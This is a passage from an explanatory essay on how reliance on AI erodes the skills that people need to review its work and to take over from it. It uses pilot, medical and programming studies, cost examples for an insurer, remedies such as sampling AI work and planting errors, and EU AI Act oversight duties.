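Likewise, a clerk could sense that something is wrong with a draft but send it anyway because she can't say what. The experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had always flown without automation, so it can't show how much skill the 16 pilots had lost. But pilots whose minds wandered more during the session triggered the stall warning more often, which fits Bainbridge's view that people who only watch lose track of what is happening.

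### Taking over

Casner and colleagues also had the pilots fly with the automation off. Their manual control was mostly intact, although only 2 of the 16 ever practised with every aid switched off. They did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. All had once trained thoroughly in navigating by radio beacon, but none still practised it. Only one completed the exercise without a significant error, and 7 misplaced the point for abandoning the landing by at least two nautical miles.

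An experiment from 1971, which Casner and colleagues cite, found the same split. After four months without flying, pilots kept their hand-eye skills but were much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of steps and recognising abnormal situations. Manual skills do need some practice. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand, and their accuracy differed significantly between groups with different amounts of practice and training. Still, most office work consists of the kinds of thinking that declined in the 1971 experiment, such as recalling rules and working out what has gone wrong.

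People also take over more slowly if they don't know what AI has done, because they have to read the work before they can repair it. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who had programmed without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code straight afterwards, compared with 48% of those who had used it. The students without AI had spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, which may explain part of the gap.

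### Why a firm spends too little on these skills

Suppose the firm with 100,000 letters has its clerks write 5,000 routine ones by hand each year to stay in practice. Each costs $5.50 more than an AI letter, so the practice costs $27,500 a year. Suppose also that once every ten years AI fails so badly that the firm needs people again, and having practised clerks saves it $400,000 in hiring and training. That is an average saving of $40,000 a year, which is more than the practice costs. But in nine years out of ten the firm sees only the cost, and a manager who has to show results each year will be tempted to cut it.

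The practice is harder to justify when AI is more reliable. If AI fails that badly only once in 20 years, the average saving falls to $20,000, which is less than the practice costs. Clerks also see fewer real failures to learn from, so they need more paid practice to keep their skills. Bainbridge writes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, and calls this perhaps the final irony.

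Trained people can also leave. Suppose it costs $20,000 to train a reviewer, who then saves the firm $12,000 a year by catching errors. If she stays three years, the firm gains $16,000. If she leaves after one, it loses $8,000 and her next employer gets a trained reviewer without paying for the training. If three in four leave after a year and the rest stay three, the firm loses money on training on average, although every reviewer would repay her training within two years if the firms that employed her shared the cost. Some employers avoid this loss by paying trainees less or making them repay the cost if they leave early.

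If many insurers use the same AI model, hiring skilled clerks only when needed is a poor substitute for keeping them on staff, because the insurers will all be looking for clerks at the same time when an update breaks the model. Firms also don't bear all the losses from missed errors. A customer who accepts a wrongly refused claim never complains, so the insurer has less reason to pay for a reviewer who would have caught the mistake.

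### Where the next reviewers come from

Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations couldn't be expected to have. People who review AI's work are in a similar position, because most of them learned the work by doing it. Fan cites several economic models in which automating entry-level tasks keeps juniors from learning what experienced colleagues know but can't easily write down. Fan also cites two early studies that found that junior hiring declined at firms that adopted AI. Any resulting decline in the quality of review would take years to appear, because today's reviewers trained before AI arrived.

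Suppose the firm with 100,000 letters needs six reviewers and loses one each year. Each replacement needs a year of writing routine letters and then a year of writing delicate ones, so the firm must always have one junior writing routine letters without AI. At about 6,700 letters a year, that costs roughly $37,000 more than having AI write them, even if she is as fast as an experienced clerk. Her second year costs nothing extra, because people should write the delicate letters anyway. If the firm gives the delicate letters to AI, it loses $145,000 a year overall, and its future reviewers miss the second year of their training.

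The firm can't save the $37,000 by starting juniors on delicate letters, because beginners learn on easy work, which is also what AI does best. Bainbridge notes that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

AI could improve training if juniors keep doing the work and use AI as a critic. In a trial that Fan describes, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while AI assessed and guided them, and improved by about one standard deviation on most measures. A junior in the complaints team could write her own reply and then ask AI what an angry customer would object to.

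### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The simplest remedy is to schedule work without AI, but the Polish study is discouraging. Its doctors already did almost half their colonoscopies without AI, and detection fell on those. If AI caused the fall, regular practice without it wasn't enough to prevent it. The study of pilots suggests that people also have to give up the right kind of help. Eleven of the 16 pilots sometimes switched off the autopilot but kept the flight director, which shows them how to steer, and Casner and colleagues think this probably doesn't keep their instrument skills sharp. A clerk who writes a letter without AI but relies on its summary of the policy is doing much the same thing.

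How often people need to practise depends on the skill. Casner and colleagues note that a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly by sight without passengers, but loses the right to fly on instruments, which takes more thinking, after only six months.

Simulators let people practise handling failures that rarely happen. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on keeping skills, notes that the armed forces have long needed this because soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never do for real. Some airlines have added simulator sessions to restore manual flying skills, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. But in Casner and colleagues' experiment, pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better when instruments failed. The researchers suggest that the training may cover only a few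 familiar failures.

An insurer could cheaply build a simulator from last year's letters by planting errors in some of them and changing the errors each time. Bainbridge warns against making the real system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it, so the planted errors should stay in the simulator.

Under rotation, people alternate between checking AI and doing the work themselves, for months at a time. The Norwegian trial comes closest to testing this. Its experienced doctors used AI for a period, went back to working without it, and did about as well as before. They had used AI for months rather than years, so the trial is weak evidence about how well a clerk would do after three years away from writing.

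A firm can also require a clerk to write down which clause applies and whether the insurer should pay before she sees AI's draft. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that researchers test such "cognitive forcing techniques" on doctors. The evidence so far is indirect. Programmers who sought explanations did better on the quiz, but they chose to work that way. In a trial with 329 students that Fan describes, prompts that only asked students to reflect led to far fewer revisions than direct feedback did, because novices often couldn't act on their reflections. Forced explanation may therefore suit experienced reviewers better than beginners.

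It also takes time. In the claims example, the clerk took 10 minutes to look up what the policy covers, and giving that step to AI saved her 6.7 minutes. Doing the look-up herself first on every letter would take more time than the AI saved. Doing it on one letter in ten would add an average of one minute per letter.

The most cost-effective way to keep oversight skills is probably to have people redo a random sample of AI's work without seeing its version. If the firm did this for 2% of its 90,000 routine letters, the 1,800 extra letters would cost $9 each, or $16,200 a year. Each of six reviewers would write a little over one letter per working day. Nobody has tested whether this is enough practice. But the firm would also learn which policies AI misreads by comparing the two versions, so the manager could point to a benefit every month instead of once in ten years.

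Redoing letters gives reviewers more practice at writing than at spotting errors, so they would still need the planted errors. They should also take some tests without AI. Two programmers can produce the same work with AI even if one has used it to practise and the other to avoid practising. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), an observational study of 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025, suggests that tests that forbid AI help to tell such programmers apart.

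### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. A system that only drafts an insurer's letters would probably not be classed as high-risk.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a system's provider to design it so that overseers can understand its limits, notice faults, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products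 that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

The Act covers spotting errors and part of taking over, since it includes the powers to override and stop the AI. It doesn't require overseers to be able to do the task without AI, or set a test of their competence. A firm might try to comply with a half-day course, but evidence from pilots suggests this would do little for someone who never practises. After a serious failure, a regulator could ask how the firm knew its overseers were competent, and the firm could give a good answer if it had records of sampled letters and planted errors.

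### Skills a firm can let go

Keeping every skill would waste money. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. The insurer's goal is to give customers correct answers on time. Its clerks can forget how to lay out a letter as long as the firm can tell whether the answers are correct and can still send them when AI fails.

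Letting a skill go makes most sense when AI does the work better than people did, including the hard cases. Allan Tucker, an AI professor also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, describes the argument that losing some skill doesn't matter as long as doctors find more cancer. In the Polish data, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when working with AI, compared with 28.4% when working alone before AI was introduced. The difference could be due to chance, but the data show no gain at these centres that would make up for a loss of skill.

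It also helps if someone without the skill can check the result. Software can compare the name and amount in a letter with the customer's record, but only someone who understands the policy can tell whether the letter describes it correctly. Where AI decides better than any person, a human check may add little, and the money may be better spent on alarms and a second, independent system.

How much skill an organisation needs to keep also depends on how much harm a failure would do. Bainbridge recommends shutting a process down automatically where that is simple and cheap, in which case nobody has to take over. An insurer that can hold its routine letters for a week while the supplier fixes a fault needs fewer practised writers than a hospital needs doctors who can work without the software. Skills that last without practice, as the pilots' manual control mostly did, need less upkeep.

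Other skills may depend on the one a firm lets go. Liu and colleagues give the example of fractions, which a calculator can handle but students need to learn before algebra. Similarly, junior clerks learn the insurer's policies by writing routine letters. If the insurer gives all of those letters to AI, it needs another way to teach the policies to the people who will check the AI's letters.
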